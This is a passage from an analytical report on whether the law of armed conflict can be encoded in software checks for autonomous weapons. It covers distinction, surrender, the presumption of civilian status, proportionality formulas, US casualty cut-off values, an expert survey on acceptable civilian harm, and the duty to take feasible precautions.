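There is also disagreement about who belongs to an armed group. The ICRC counts only those whose continuous function is to fight, so the group's cook is a civilian, while a cook in a state's army is a lawful target. Critics object that this gives irregular fighters an advantage over soldiers. They also dispute the guidance's view that assembling roadside bombs in a workshop is usually too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation. The programmer has to choose a side in each dispute. (A later section discusses proposals to ban autonomous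 weapons aimed at people.)

### Surrender and incapacity

Article 41 protects people who are out of the fight, meaning anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

The surrender test depends on intention, but the person has to express that intention, which makes the test easier for a machine to apply. Designers could list signals such as a white flag, raised hands or a dropped weapon. But the law has no complete list, and a soldier who sees a drone overhead may wave a shirt or lie face down with his arms spread. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight in the circumstances, so leaving a gesture off the list would not excuse a strike on someone who used it to surrender.

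If an enforcer held fire at any gesture that might mean surrender, enemy soldiers would soon learn to fake such gestures. Faking surrender to kill is perfidy and therefore illegal, but it would still work against a machine that responded the same way every time.

Perfect sensors could measure a wounded soldier's pulse and blood loss, but the legal question is whether his wounds leave him unable to defend himself. A man with a shattered leg can still fire a rifle. If he is crawling, he may be trying to escape or looking for a bandage. In most such cases, a drone can wait and see at little risk, while a soldier a few metres away may not be able to.

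### When status is in doubt

Better sensors reduce doubt, but it may still be unclear whether the man on the roof is directing a mortar. In case of doubt, parties to the Protocol must presume that he is a civilian. A program can represent this doubt with a third value, "unknown", which the enforcer treats as a reason to block the attack. It allows an attack only if it can establish that the person is a member or a participant.

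The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, has changed its position. Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War* reports that the December 2016 edition of the Pentagon's manual denied that the law contained a presumption of civilian status. According to the Lieber Institute, the department had long considered such a presumption neither legally required nor operationally advisable.

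The manual reversed this position in July 2023. In a statement that Just Security published as *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. She added that commanders could still make timely decisions in good faith, and that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government.

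The US wording and the Protocol's wording could lead to different programs. Under the Protocol, the presumption applies when there is doubt, whereas under the US wording, information that indicates a military objective ends it, even if some doubt remains. The phone call about the trucks is at least some indication that the man is a participant, so a programmer working from the US wording could argue that it removes his protection. A programmer working from the Protocol would probably keep it.

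The practical effect of the change is unclear. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls it a mistake that could endanger both groups. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, expects its effect to be limited and says it has created confusion about implementation. Officers can work with a vague standard, but a programmer has to specify what kind of information, and how much, ends the presumption.

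### Where a narrow encoding could work

The strongest argument for encoding distinction is that an enforcer doesn't need to reproduce the whole law. Since humanitarian law never obliges anyone to attack, a rule can block many lawful strikes as long as it never permits an unlawful one. Designers only need conditions that guarantee a target is lawful.

Objects that are military by nature are the obvious place to start. Just Security's examples include military aircraft, air-defence systems and weapons for attacking ships. It describes their qualification as permanent, whereas qualification by use or purpose can lapse. Designers could therefore avoid most of the inferences with a rule such as

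$$\text{engage} \rightarrow \text{type on list} \land \text{enemy} \land \text{inside area} \land \text{no civilians} \land \neg\text{surrendering}$$

The rule works best for missiles. A missile approaching a ship has no crew or civilian use and can't surrender, and destroying it offers an obvious advantage. With perfect sensors, a program could settle every predicate by a look-up or an observation, so distinction can be formalised for this target. Uncrewed attack drones are similar, but Ukraine has kept a person in the decision to intercept them. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's new interceptors can guide themselves to incoming Shahed-type drones, but only after an operator has selected the target and ordered the engagement.

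A rule for attacking warships needs more conditions. Several navies may operate the same class of ship, so its shape doesn't establish its nationality, and a museum ship can look the same as one in service. Hospital ships and shipwrecked sailors in the water are protected from attack, and a crew can surrender by hauling down its flag. Designers could write a check for each of these cases, and there are few others on the open sea.

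The rule needs conditions beyond identifying a tank. Destroying a burnt-out tank offers no definite advantage, so the rule also needs a test of whether the tank can move or fire. It must also account for a crew that climbs out with their hands up. The "no civilians" condition is the hardest to check, because the enforcer has to determine the status of every person in the desert, which is the problem that the narrow rule was meant to avoid.

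Designers can replace that condition with a stricter one that sensors can observe and that doesn't mention civilians, such as "nobody outside a military vehicle within 500 metres". But infantry often accompany tanks, so the weapon would rarely fire, and the enemy could protect a tank by posting one soldier beside it. Commanders would want to relax the condition to "no unarmed person". The weapon could then attack a tank beside a shepherd with a rifle without the enforcer checking whether he is a civilian.

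The list of types can also grow. Some lawyers have suggested that oil installations and main transport routes are military by nature. Just Security rejects this, because such objects qualify as military objectives only through their use or purpose, if at all. If a state added refineries to the list, its enforcer would treat every refinery in the area as a permanent target, and the rule would no longer guarantee that targets are lawful.

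Lawyers could test a narrow rule before anyone used it. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, presents realistic situations in which armed forces could use autonomous weapons for targeting. A panel of lawyers could decide which strikes in those scenarios would be lawful, without seeing the program's answers. If the program permitted even one strike on an unlawful target, that would disprove the guarantee. Blocking lawful strikes would not disprove it, but if the program blocked enough of them, the weapon would have little military use.

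## Can the rule of proportionality be formalised?

A weapon that fires only where no civilians are present does not need a proportionality rule. But towns are rarely free of civilians, so an enforcer that permits any strikes there needs a rule for how much civilian harm is too much. Article 51(5)(b) gives that rule, but to encode it, a programmer would have to define the harm the attacker expects, the advantage the attacker anticipates, and the word "excessive".

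### Term by term

*Joint Symposium*, an EJIL: Talk! blog post on a Chatham House report about proportionality, explains that the rule covers only civilian harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective. Killing civilians on purpose violates the rule of distinction however many are killed, so a program should check distinction first.

| Term | What a program can estimate | What someone has to value |
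|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | The reach of the blast, the number of people present, the chance that each one dies | How injuries and damaged homes compare with deaths |
| Concrete and direct military advantage | The chance of destroying the target, the time the enemy needs to repair it | How much the loss matters to the attacker's plan |
| Excessive | Nothing | How much harm is too much for that advantage |

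Estimating deaths is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a bomb's effects cover 2,000 square metres of a district with 10 people per 1,000 square metres, and engineers expect it to kill one in five of the people it reaches. It would reach 20 people, so the estimate is 20 × 0.2, or four deaths.

Two strikes that would each kill four people on average can carry very different risks. One may be almost certain to kill four people, while the other has a one-in-25 chance of killing 100 people sheltering in a basement and otherwise kills nobody. Article 51 bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but it doesn't specify whether planners should use the average, the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one.

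Injuries and damage to civilian objects also count under the rule. To add them to deaths, a program needs to be told, for example, how many lost limbs or destroyed homes equal one death. Lawyers also disagree about whether a child's death should weigh more than an adult's, and sensor data cannot resolve that disagreement.

On the usual reading, "concrete and direct" excludes advantages that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. The phrase limits which advantages count but does not quantify them.

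The Protocol doesn't define "excessive". The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, sets a higher bar for criminal liability. Its Article 8(2)(b)(iv) requires harm that was "clearly excessive", as the legal magazine JUSTICE notes. A strike can therefore violate the Protocol without being a war crime under the Statute, and an enforcer programmed with the criminal standard would allow some strikes that the Protocol prohibits.

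### What the US military calculates

The United States makes these estimates with a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation. It appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009, reissued in 2015). The published method has up to five levels of increasing detail. Planners stop at the first level that shows little risk, and only the last level estimates the number of casualties. Defense Daily, a US trade publication, reports that analysts study civilians' routines around the target and use software to help with the estimate. Planners then compare weapons and recommend ways to reduce the harm.

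The result depends on population data, which may be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that he used historical census figures. He also said that US forces never compare expected deaths with actual deaths, because they no longer investigate on the ground. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well a single tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said such statistics are both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differ.

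A force needs a reliable count of civilian deaths to calibrate its estimates, but the number may be uncertain even after an attack. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon attributed all 153 deaths to three strikes in Yemen without visiting the sites or interviewing anyone. Airwars had reported that the same campaign may have killed at least 258 civilians. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents, so its figure may rise.

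### A cut-off for approval

For some years the United States also used a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior leaders. With *H* for the estimated number of casualties, an enforcer could apply it as

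$$\text{release} \rightarrow (H \leq \text{NCV}) \lor \mathsf{once}_{\leq 1\text{h}}\,\text{senior approval}$$

This is easy to check, but it determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. With an NCV of five, a commander could approve a strike on one sentry that is expected to kill three civilians, and the strike could still be disproportionate. With an NCV of zero, a strike expected to kill one civilian would need a senior officer's approval even if it would stop a rocket attack on a city.

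Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, described to Defense Daily where the numbers came from. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree numbers in advance, partly so that commanders could overcome such objections. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later limits varied with the target. Gersten said the limit was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

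Gersten also said that when a strike exceeded the cut-off during the campaign against Islamic State, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for an NCV of 15. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Under a zero cut-off, commanders could therefore still accept civilian deaths, but they had to stop and ask first, and an officer still judged whether the strike was proportionate.

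The Pentagon stopped using NCVs in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful. Officials later considered bringing them back or adopting a non-numerical alternative. The edition of the instruction that dropped them is classified, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a numerical cut-off has returned.

In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed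 an AI assistant to speed up the work. CBS News reports that a small office for reducing civilian harm was still running training programmes in 2026 despite cuts. None of these decisions changed the legal rule, but an enforcer that contained only the approval thresholds would have become more permissive.

### Two officers, one formula

To turn the estimates into a legal verdict, a program also needs a way to compare deaths with military advantage. The simplest is

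$$\text{permit if } H \leq w \times A$$

where *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *A* is a rating of the military advantage, and *w* is the number of deaths the officer will accept per unit of advantage. Suppose two officers assess the same strike:

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 4 | 4 |
| Rating of the advantage | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths accepted per unit of advantage | 0.5 | 0.3 |
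| Most deaths accepted | 5 | 3 |
| Verdict | Permit | Forbid |

The officers agree about the target, the harm, the advantage and the formula. They disagree only about the weight, and any weight of 0.4 or more permits the strike. Better sensors wouldn't settle the disagreement, because no fact about the target determines the right weight. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can name the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths. In the experiment described below, he and his colleagues had hoped that experts could name it.

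The rating can hide the same disagreement. If the second officer rates the advantage at 14 instead of 10, the limit rises to 4.2 deaths and the strike passes. The scale has no natural unit, and only the product of weight and rating affects the verdict, so someone reading the log later couldn't tell whether the officer valued the target more highly or had become more willing to accept deaths.

An armed force could use the same weight in every enforcer. Its decisions would be more consistent, and its lawyers would have a specific number to challenge. But someone would have to choose that weight as a matter of policy, before knowing the targets. The formula also assumes that acceptable harm rises in proportion to the target's rating, which nothing in the treaty supports. At a weight of 0.4, for example, a target rated 1,000 would justify 400 civilian deaths.

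### One strike or the attack as a whole

The verdict also depends on what the officers count as the attack. When they joined the Protocol, the United Kingdom, Germany and several other states declared that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. The Rome Statute similarly refers to the "overall" advantage.

Suppose the disputed strike is the first of three in a single attack on an air-defence network. The cautious officer, whose weight is 0.3, would get these results:

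| | Expected deaths | Advantage | Most deaths accepted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | 4 | 10 | 3 | Forbid |
| Second strike | 1 | 10 | 3 | Permit |
| Third strike | 1 | 10 | 3 | Permit |
| Whole attack | 6 | 30 | 9 | Permit |

The officer forbids the first strike alone but permits an attack that includes it, because the other two strikes cause so little harm that the total is acceptable. Leaving out the first strike would save an expected four lives and lose a third of the advantage. A program that checks only the total would miss this option, which the officer should consider.

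Counting strikes separately can also mislead. If three bridges cross a river, destroying one gains little because the enemy can use the others, while destroying all three may cut off an army. The whole-attack reading describes the advantage better in this case. But if the aircraft assigned to the second and third bridges turn back, the first strike loses most of its value. An enforcer on the first aircraft would have to receive this information before the bomb falls.

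Someone must also decide how far "the whole" extends. If it includes the entire war, the advantage is victory, and hardly any harm looks excessive by comparison. EJIL: Talk! says the harm to be weighed is that expected from a specific attack, but also that lawyers do not agree on what an "attack" is. The safest design would have a commander enter the boundaries before the first strike and would apply them to both harm and advantage. Otherwise, a planner could weigh the deaths from one strike against the gains from a month-long campaign.

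### How far do experts agree?

If experts mostly chose similar limits on collateral harm, a programmer could copy those limits. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. The experiment also appeared in a law journal as *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

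Each participant read about two possible strikes by a country defending itself against an invasion. One target was the enemy's military headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, and the other was a fairly small air base, one of three. Both were near densely populated areas, and the researchers specified that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate could then forbid any civilian deaths, allow almost any number, name a maximum, or say that they couldn't give a reasoned answer.

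The researchers also varied details that shouldn't matter. They changed the order of the two strikes, described them as either past or future, and told some participants that the strike would kill about 30 civilians.

Most of the academics and officers avoided the two extreme answers, while the public divided fairly evenly among zero, almost any number and a specific maximum. On average, the academics and officers also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. Statman and colleagues conclude that both groups understood the principle. But those who named a maximum gave very different numbers:

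| Target and group | Median maximum | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, academics | 125 | 50 to 500 |
| Headquarters, officers | 50 | 30 to 200 |
| Headquarters, public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base, academics | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Air base, officers | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Air base, public | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The middle half of the academics' answers for the headquarters spans a tenfold range, and a quarter of the answers lie above it. If all the academics placed the same value on the target, their weights would differ far more than the two officers' weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Combat experience and academic field explained little of the disagreement. Nationality explained more. American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their foreign counterparts, and disagreed more among themselves.

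The ranges describe a minority of each group, because only 66 academics and 99 officers named a maximum for the headquarters. Statman and colleagues report that irrelevant details influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. That evidence is weak, because none of those effects was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

A more serious difficulty is that the scenarios described the military advantage only in words. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor who wrote a response to the experiment, suggests that some participants may have disagreed about the value of the target rather than the acceptable number of deaths. As with the officer's log, we can't tell from the answers which it was. Either disagreement leaves a programmer with the same problem, because the enforcer needs both numbers.

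Kremnitzer proposes expressing the military advantage in lives saved wherever possible. A weight of 0.5 would then mean accepting one civilian death for every two lives saved, which a lawyer could at least understand and debate. He also suggests asking what loss among one's own civilians would seem acceptable if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. Both ideas would help people choose a weight more honestly, but someone would still have to decide whether saving a soldier justifies killing a civilian.

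Amichai Cohen, another Israeli law professor, responds that the law is deliberately vague and that the rule was not supposed to yield a number. He says the protection comes from duties of care to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians and investigate afterwards. He adds that international courts have never convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. In the few convictions involving proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

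A later philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality*, treats the disagreement as a serious reason to doubt that experts can give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. That may help in training officers, but it gives a programmer even less to encode than the treaty does.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman still think the rule is useful at the extremes. In their view, experts can reliably recognise a strike whose expected harm is grossly excessive, and the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind. An enforcer could perhaps learn to recognise those strikes too. But most real decisions fall between the extremes, where the experts disagree.

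### The doctrine of double effect as logic

Logicians have formalised the doctrine of double effect, a related principle from moral philosophy that specifies when someone may take an action with both good and bad effects. Statman and colleagues trace the law's treatment of incidental harm to this doctrine, and Arkin's governor used a version of it.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) set out conditions for a permissible action:

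1. No rule forbids the action.
2. Its net benefit is greater than a threshold, γ.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would prefer a situation in which the action was unnecessary.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised the first four conditions and left the fifth for later work because it requires difficult reasoning about situations that did not occur. The second condition needs a utility function, which assigns a number to every effect at every moment. They assume that someone supplies this function. In their simulations, each death counts as −1, everything else counts as 0, and γ is 0.5.

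They simulated two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push one person in front of it, which kills that person and stops the trolley. The program permitted the switch and rejected the push, and the two cases differed only on the fourth condition.

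To check that condition, the program removes from its model every statement that mentions the person harmed, then tests whether the good effect still follows. The switch still saves the two people if nobody is on the other track, but nothing stops the trolley if there is nobody to push. In a strike on an army truck, the test would remove the nearby civilians and find that the bomb still destroys the truck, so their deaths are a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is imperfect. It can give unintuitive results when the harm and the benefit involve the same object.

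The verdict on the switch also depends on a threshold, γ, that the programmers chose. Letting one person die instead of two is a net gain of 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5. If γ were 1.5, the same logic would forbid the switch. The proof is rigorous, but setting the threshold requires the same kind of judgement as setting the officers' weight.

The logic would be difficult to apply to a learned planner because the program must determine what the planner intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other satisfies the doctrine, although both take the same action. A checker can read the explicit goal of a conventional planner, but a black-box system has no such goal to read, and asking it to state its intention means trusting its answer.

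The 2017 version also can't represent uncertainty. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) restates the first two conditions in terms of what the agent believes when it acts. This is closer to the law, which judges attackers by what they could expect. The 2019 version still lacks probabilities, so it couldn't distinguish the strike that will almost certainly kill four people from the one that might kill 100.

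Even a complete version of the doctrine would differ from the legal rule:

| | Double effect | Proportionality in law |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The agent may not intend the harm | The test compares expected harm with anticipated advantage; distinction covers deliberate attacks on civilians |
| Benefits that count | Any effect with positive utility | Only a concrete and direct military advantage |
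| Balance required | The benefit must exceed the harm by a margin | The harm must not be excessive |
| Reluctance | The agent must regret the need to act | Irrelevant |

These differences can make the doctrine stricter or looser than the law. If harm and benefit are equal, the doctrine forbids the strike, though a lawyer might not call the harm excessive. (Kremnitzer would bring the law closer to the doctrine by requiring the advantage to be significantly greater than the harm.) But if the utility function counts damage to the enemy's economy as a benefit, the doctrine could permit a strike whose benefits don't count under the law.

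### A ceiling on civilian deaths

A designer could avoid defining "excessive" by setting a fixed ceiling, *N*, and blocking every strike expected to kill more civilians than that. Like the narrow rules for distinction, a ceiling may block lawful strikes. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that there is strong evidence that lower non-combatant casualty cut-off values (NCVs) lead to better outcomes for civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that such numbers force a discussion of what harm is acceptable. Both were talking about thresholds above which a strike needs higher approval. A hard ceiling would restrain commanders more, because no superior could approve an exception.

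The expert experiment suggests one way to choose the number. Three-quarters of the officers who named a maximum for the headquarters would have accepted at least 30 deaths, so a ceiling of 30 would stay within what most of them considered proportionate. But they were judging an attack on an enemy's national headquarters, and 30 deaths would be far too many for an attack on a single truck.

Any ceiling above zero has this problem. With a ceiling of five, the enforcer would permit a strike on a nearly worthless vehicle even if it was expected to kill four people. Designers could set a lower ceiling for less important targets, but someone would then have to decide how many deaths each type of target justifies, as in the governor's table. A ceiling of zero removes the need to compare deaths with advantage, but it doesn't cover injuries or destroyed homes, which would need separate limits.

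The ceiling also applies to estimated deaths, not actual ones. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a bomb on a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The officer who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused had he known. An estimate based only on what he knew would probably have fallen below even a low ceiling. BuzzFeed News describes a similar failure at Hatra in Iraq, where a strike killed civilians under a standard of "NCV = 0".

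A lawyer can't condemn the Mosul strike simply because of the death toll. Investigators may consider only the information available at the time, as Broude and Levy (2019) explain in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, an experimental study of how people judge military decisions afterwards. An enforcer's log would help investigators if it recorded the estimate, its sources and their age. The enforcer could also refuse any estimate based on surveillance more than a few hours old, which would have been a more useful check in Mosul than the ceiling.

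An enforcer that limits only single strikes, like Arkin's governor, keeps no running total of deaths. Designers could add a daily limit, which is easy to check. But the enforcer might then block a vital strike in the evening because strikes of little military value had used up the limit that morning.

Strict ceilings also have military disadvantages. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that the near-zero standard used against Islamic State prolonged the campaign and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. He also warns that an enemy can gain a sanctuary by surrounding itself with civilians. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but an enforcer with a fixed ceiling would make the tactic more reliable, because an enemy who learned that the limit was five would need only six civilians to block a strike.

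A ceiling can also become an allowance. Gersten's account suggests that commanders wanted the early limits partly to end arguments with lawyers: if the number was six and the estimate was four, the strike could proceed. To prevent this, designers could require a separate judgement for every strike below the ceiling:

$$\text{release} \rightarrow (H \leq N) \land \mathsf{once}_{\leq 1\text{h}}\,\text{judged proportionate}$$

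The enforcer could also require log entries for the duties Cohen lists, such as a recent count of civilians in the area, and either a warning or a reason for not giving one. It could check that a commander had made those entries within the hour, but not whether the commander had weighed the harm as a reasonable commander would.

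## Which other legal standards resist formal encoding, and why?

The duty in Article 57 to give civilians an "effective" advance warning has both clear and doubtful cases. Leaflets that reach every household two days before an attack are clearly an effective warning, while a radio message in a language that nobody in the town speaks clearly is not. A text message sent during a power cut is harder to classify, as is a small charge dropped on the roof five minutes before the real bomb. A programmer could add both cases to the definition, but a doubtful case that nobody had listed would soon turn up.

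The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that drafters can't remove this problem because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't decided what they want to happen in the cases they didn't foresee. When the toy car arrives, someone has to choose between the children's fun and the quiet of the park, and can't settle that choice by measuring the toy car. Vestner describes many targeting provisions as open-textured and highly dependent on context.

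### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule. The legislature has decided in advance how fast is too fast, so a camera can enforce the limit. A duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard, because someone has to decide what is safe in the actual conditions, such as fog or ice. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they fit some cases badly. For example, a rule requiring at least two hours' warning before an attack could leave too little time to evacuate a hospital with patients on ventilators, and would be pointless for an empty shed.

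An enforcer can apply only rules, so whoever encodes a standard has to turn it into a rule and decide what it requires before anyone knows the facts. Article 57 mostly leaves that decision to the people present at the time.

### Four obstacles

A standard can resist encoding for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Have the families left the building? | Better sensors, records or communications |
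| A term without a settled meaning | Is a charge dropped on a roof an "effective" warning? | A ruling, or agreement among lawyers |
| Values that someone must weigh | Is a clearer picture worth the risk of losing a drone? | Nothing; someone has to choose |
| Disagreement between states about the law | Does custom require attackers to presume that a school is in civilian use? | A treaty, or a change in what states do and accept |

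Better technology can supply missing facts, but only facts that already exist. No sensor can detect a decision that an enemy commander has not yet made. For the other obstacles, technology can at most show people where they need to decide something. For example, a program could search for past cases in which lawyers disagreed about what counts as "effective", but it couldn't settle the disagreement.

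Giving two competent lawyers the same complete description of a situation can show which obstacle applies. If the description settles their disagreement, they were only missing facts. Otherwise, they can be asked why they still disagree. They may define a word differently, weigh the same harm differently or follow the legal positions of different governments.

Real disputes often mix up uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about whether those facts fit a legal category. *Targeting People* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even with data on clothing, gestures and location. Michael Schmitt, a law professor then at the US Naval War College, treats a visible weapon as evidence in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He says that it raises the probability that someone is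 a combatant, while a sensor recognising a child lowers it. The two claims are compatible. It makes sense to use a probability when a fact is missing, but a programmer can't use it to decide whether known facts fit the legal category.

Disagreement about the law can leave a programmer with no rule to encode. For example, experts disagree about whether the Protocol's presumption that a school or house is not in military use is also customary law. Schmitt reports that the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, handles this disagreement with the wording that attackers in doubt may strike such an object only "following a careful assessment", a position he calls tautological. Both camps could accept the phrase because it leaves open what an attacker should do if doubt remains after the assessment, which a programmer needs to know.

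### Feasible precautions

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Schmitt illustrates this with a reconnaissance drone that could help an autonomous weapon find enemy forces. If the drone would measurably improve identification and the attacker could practicably send it, the attacker may not use the weapon without it. But sending the drone is not feasible if the improvement doesn't justify the risk of losing it, or if another operation needs the drone more, perhaps because it would spare more civilians there.

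A good network could supply the drone's position and fuel level, but how much risk a clearer picture justifies is a value judgment. The meaning of "feasible" is also unsettled for machines. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that lawyers must redefine the feasibility of precautions for attacks by autonomous weapons. One likely reason is that a machine has no life to protect. It could fly low over a village for a better look or, as Sassòli suggests, delay the use of force until the last moment. If feasibility depends on what the machine can do, the law requires more precautions from a drone than from a pilot. Nobody has settled how many drones a force must risk to meet that requirement.

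An enforcer can't decide whether a precaution was feasible, but it can stop people from skipping the question. Designers could list the standard precautions, such as a second sensor, a smaller munition, a later time and a warning. For each one, the enforcer would require either a recent record that someone took it or a reason from a named officer:

$$\text{release} \rightarrow (\text{taken}_1 \lor \text{excused}_1) \land \dots \land (\text{taken}_n \lor \text{excused}_n)$$

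The program could check some of an officer's stated reasons against other data. If an officer writes that no reconnaissance drone was available but the fleet log shows two on the runway, the program can block the release, but it can't check whether "too risky" was a good reason.

A force makes some choices before the enforcer on a weapon runs. Schmitt concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a weapon under human control would cause less civilian harm, do the job as well and put its operator at no significant risk. Likewise, a force may not attack electrical substations if attacking transmission lines would achieve the same military result with less danger to civilians. A force would have to build checks on these choices into its planning software.

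### Cancelling an attack under way

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. An enforcer can carry out this duty itself by sending an abort command, but it can't make anyone collect the wounded.

A guided munition might fly for 40 seconds and be able to turn away until 8 seconds before impact. The enforcer could then repeat its checks throughout the first 32 seconds. It could divert the munition if a bus entered the blast area 15 seconds before impact, but not if the bus entered 5 seconds before. The designers would also need a safe place to send the munition, and the enforcer would have to keep checking that it was still safe.

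The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on what "becomes apparent", and a munition without a camera will never detect a civilian bus. If the duty covered only what the munition's sensors detect, a force could escape it by fitting worse sensors. The duty of constant care points against that reading, but the treaty doesn't say how hard an attacker must keep looking.

The reason for an attack can also disappear without any visible change at the target. Schmitt gives the example of a command post that is worth much more early in a conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat, though a drone watching the building might detect no difference. Sassòli therefore says that autonomous weapons need constant updates on military advantage. An enforcer can check the age of the latest update and abort if it is too old. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, which Schmitt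 cites, similarly requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time that commanders intended, or else stop or ask a person.

Automation can also leave less time for circumstances to change. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that civilians are less likely to arrive if the strike follows quickly after identification. They write that in Libya in 2011, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to target fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city. The allies asked the United States for drones. Fewer facts go out of date when strikes are faster, but someone still has to decide whether new harm is excessive.

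### The reasonable commander

Courts often judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. The best-known wording comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. In the ICTY's summary, the proportionality test is based on "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator". The court asks whether that person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

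An enforcer can require a commander to open the latest surveillance report before approving a strike, and it can record what was on the screen, how old that information was and how long the commander had to decide. With an autonomous weapon, the "actual perpetrator" is presumably the person who activated it, so the log should also record what that person knew at activation, which may be hours before the strike. The enforcer can't check whether the commander used the report reasonably. According to Schmitt, a reasonable attacker who is in doubt also considers the danger to friendly troops, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity later. He accepts that a standard based on human reasonableness is hard to translate into software.

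This standard also gives commanders a significant margin of appreciation, as Vestner notes, so two officers could make opposite decisions about the same strike and both act lawfully. A program that returns one answer for each set of facts can't reproduce that margin. It could at most flag decisions that nearly all experienced officers would reject.

Programmers should also be careful about copying a criminal court's test. Where a victim's status was in doubt, the ICTY required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the accused is acquitted. Under the Protocol, however, an attacker with the same evidence must presume that the person is a civilian. An enforcer built on the courtroom test would allow shots that the Protocol forbids.

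### Cannot delegate, or should not?

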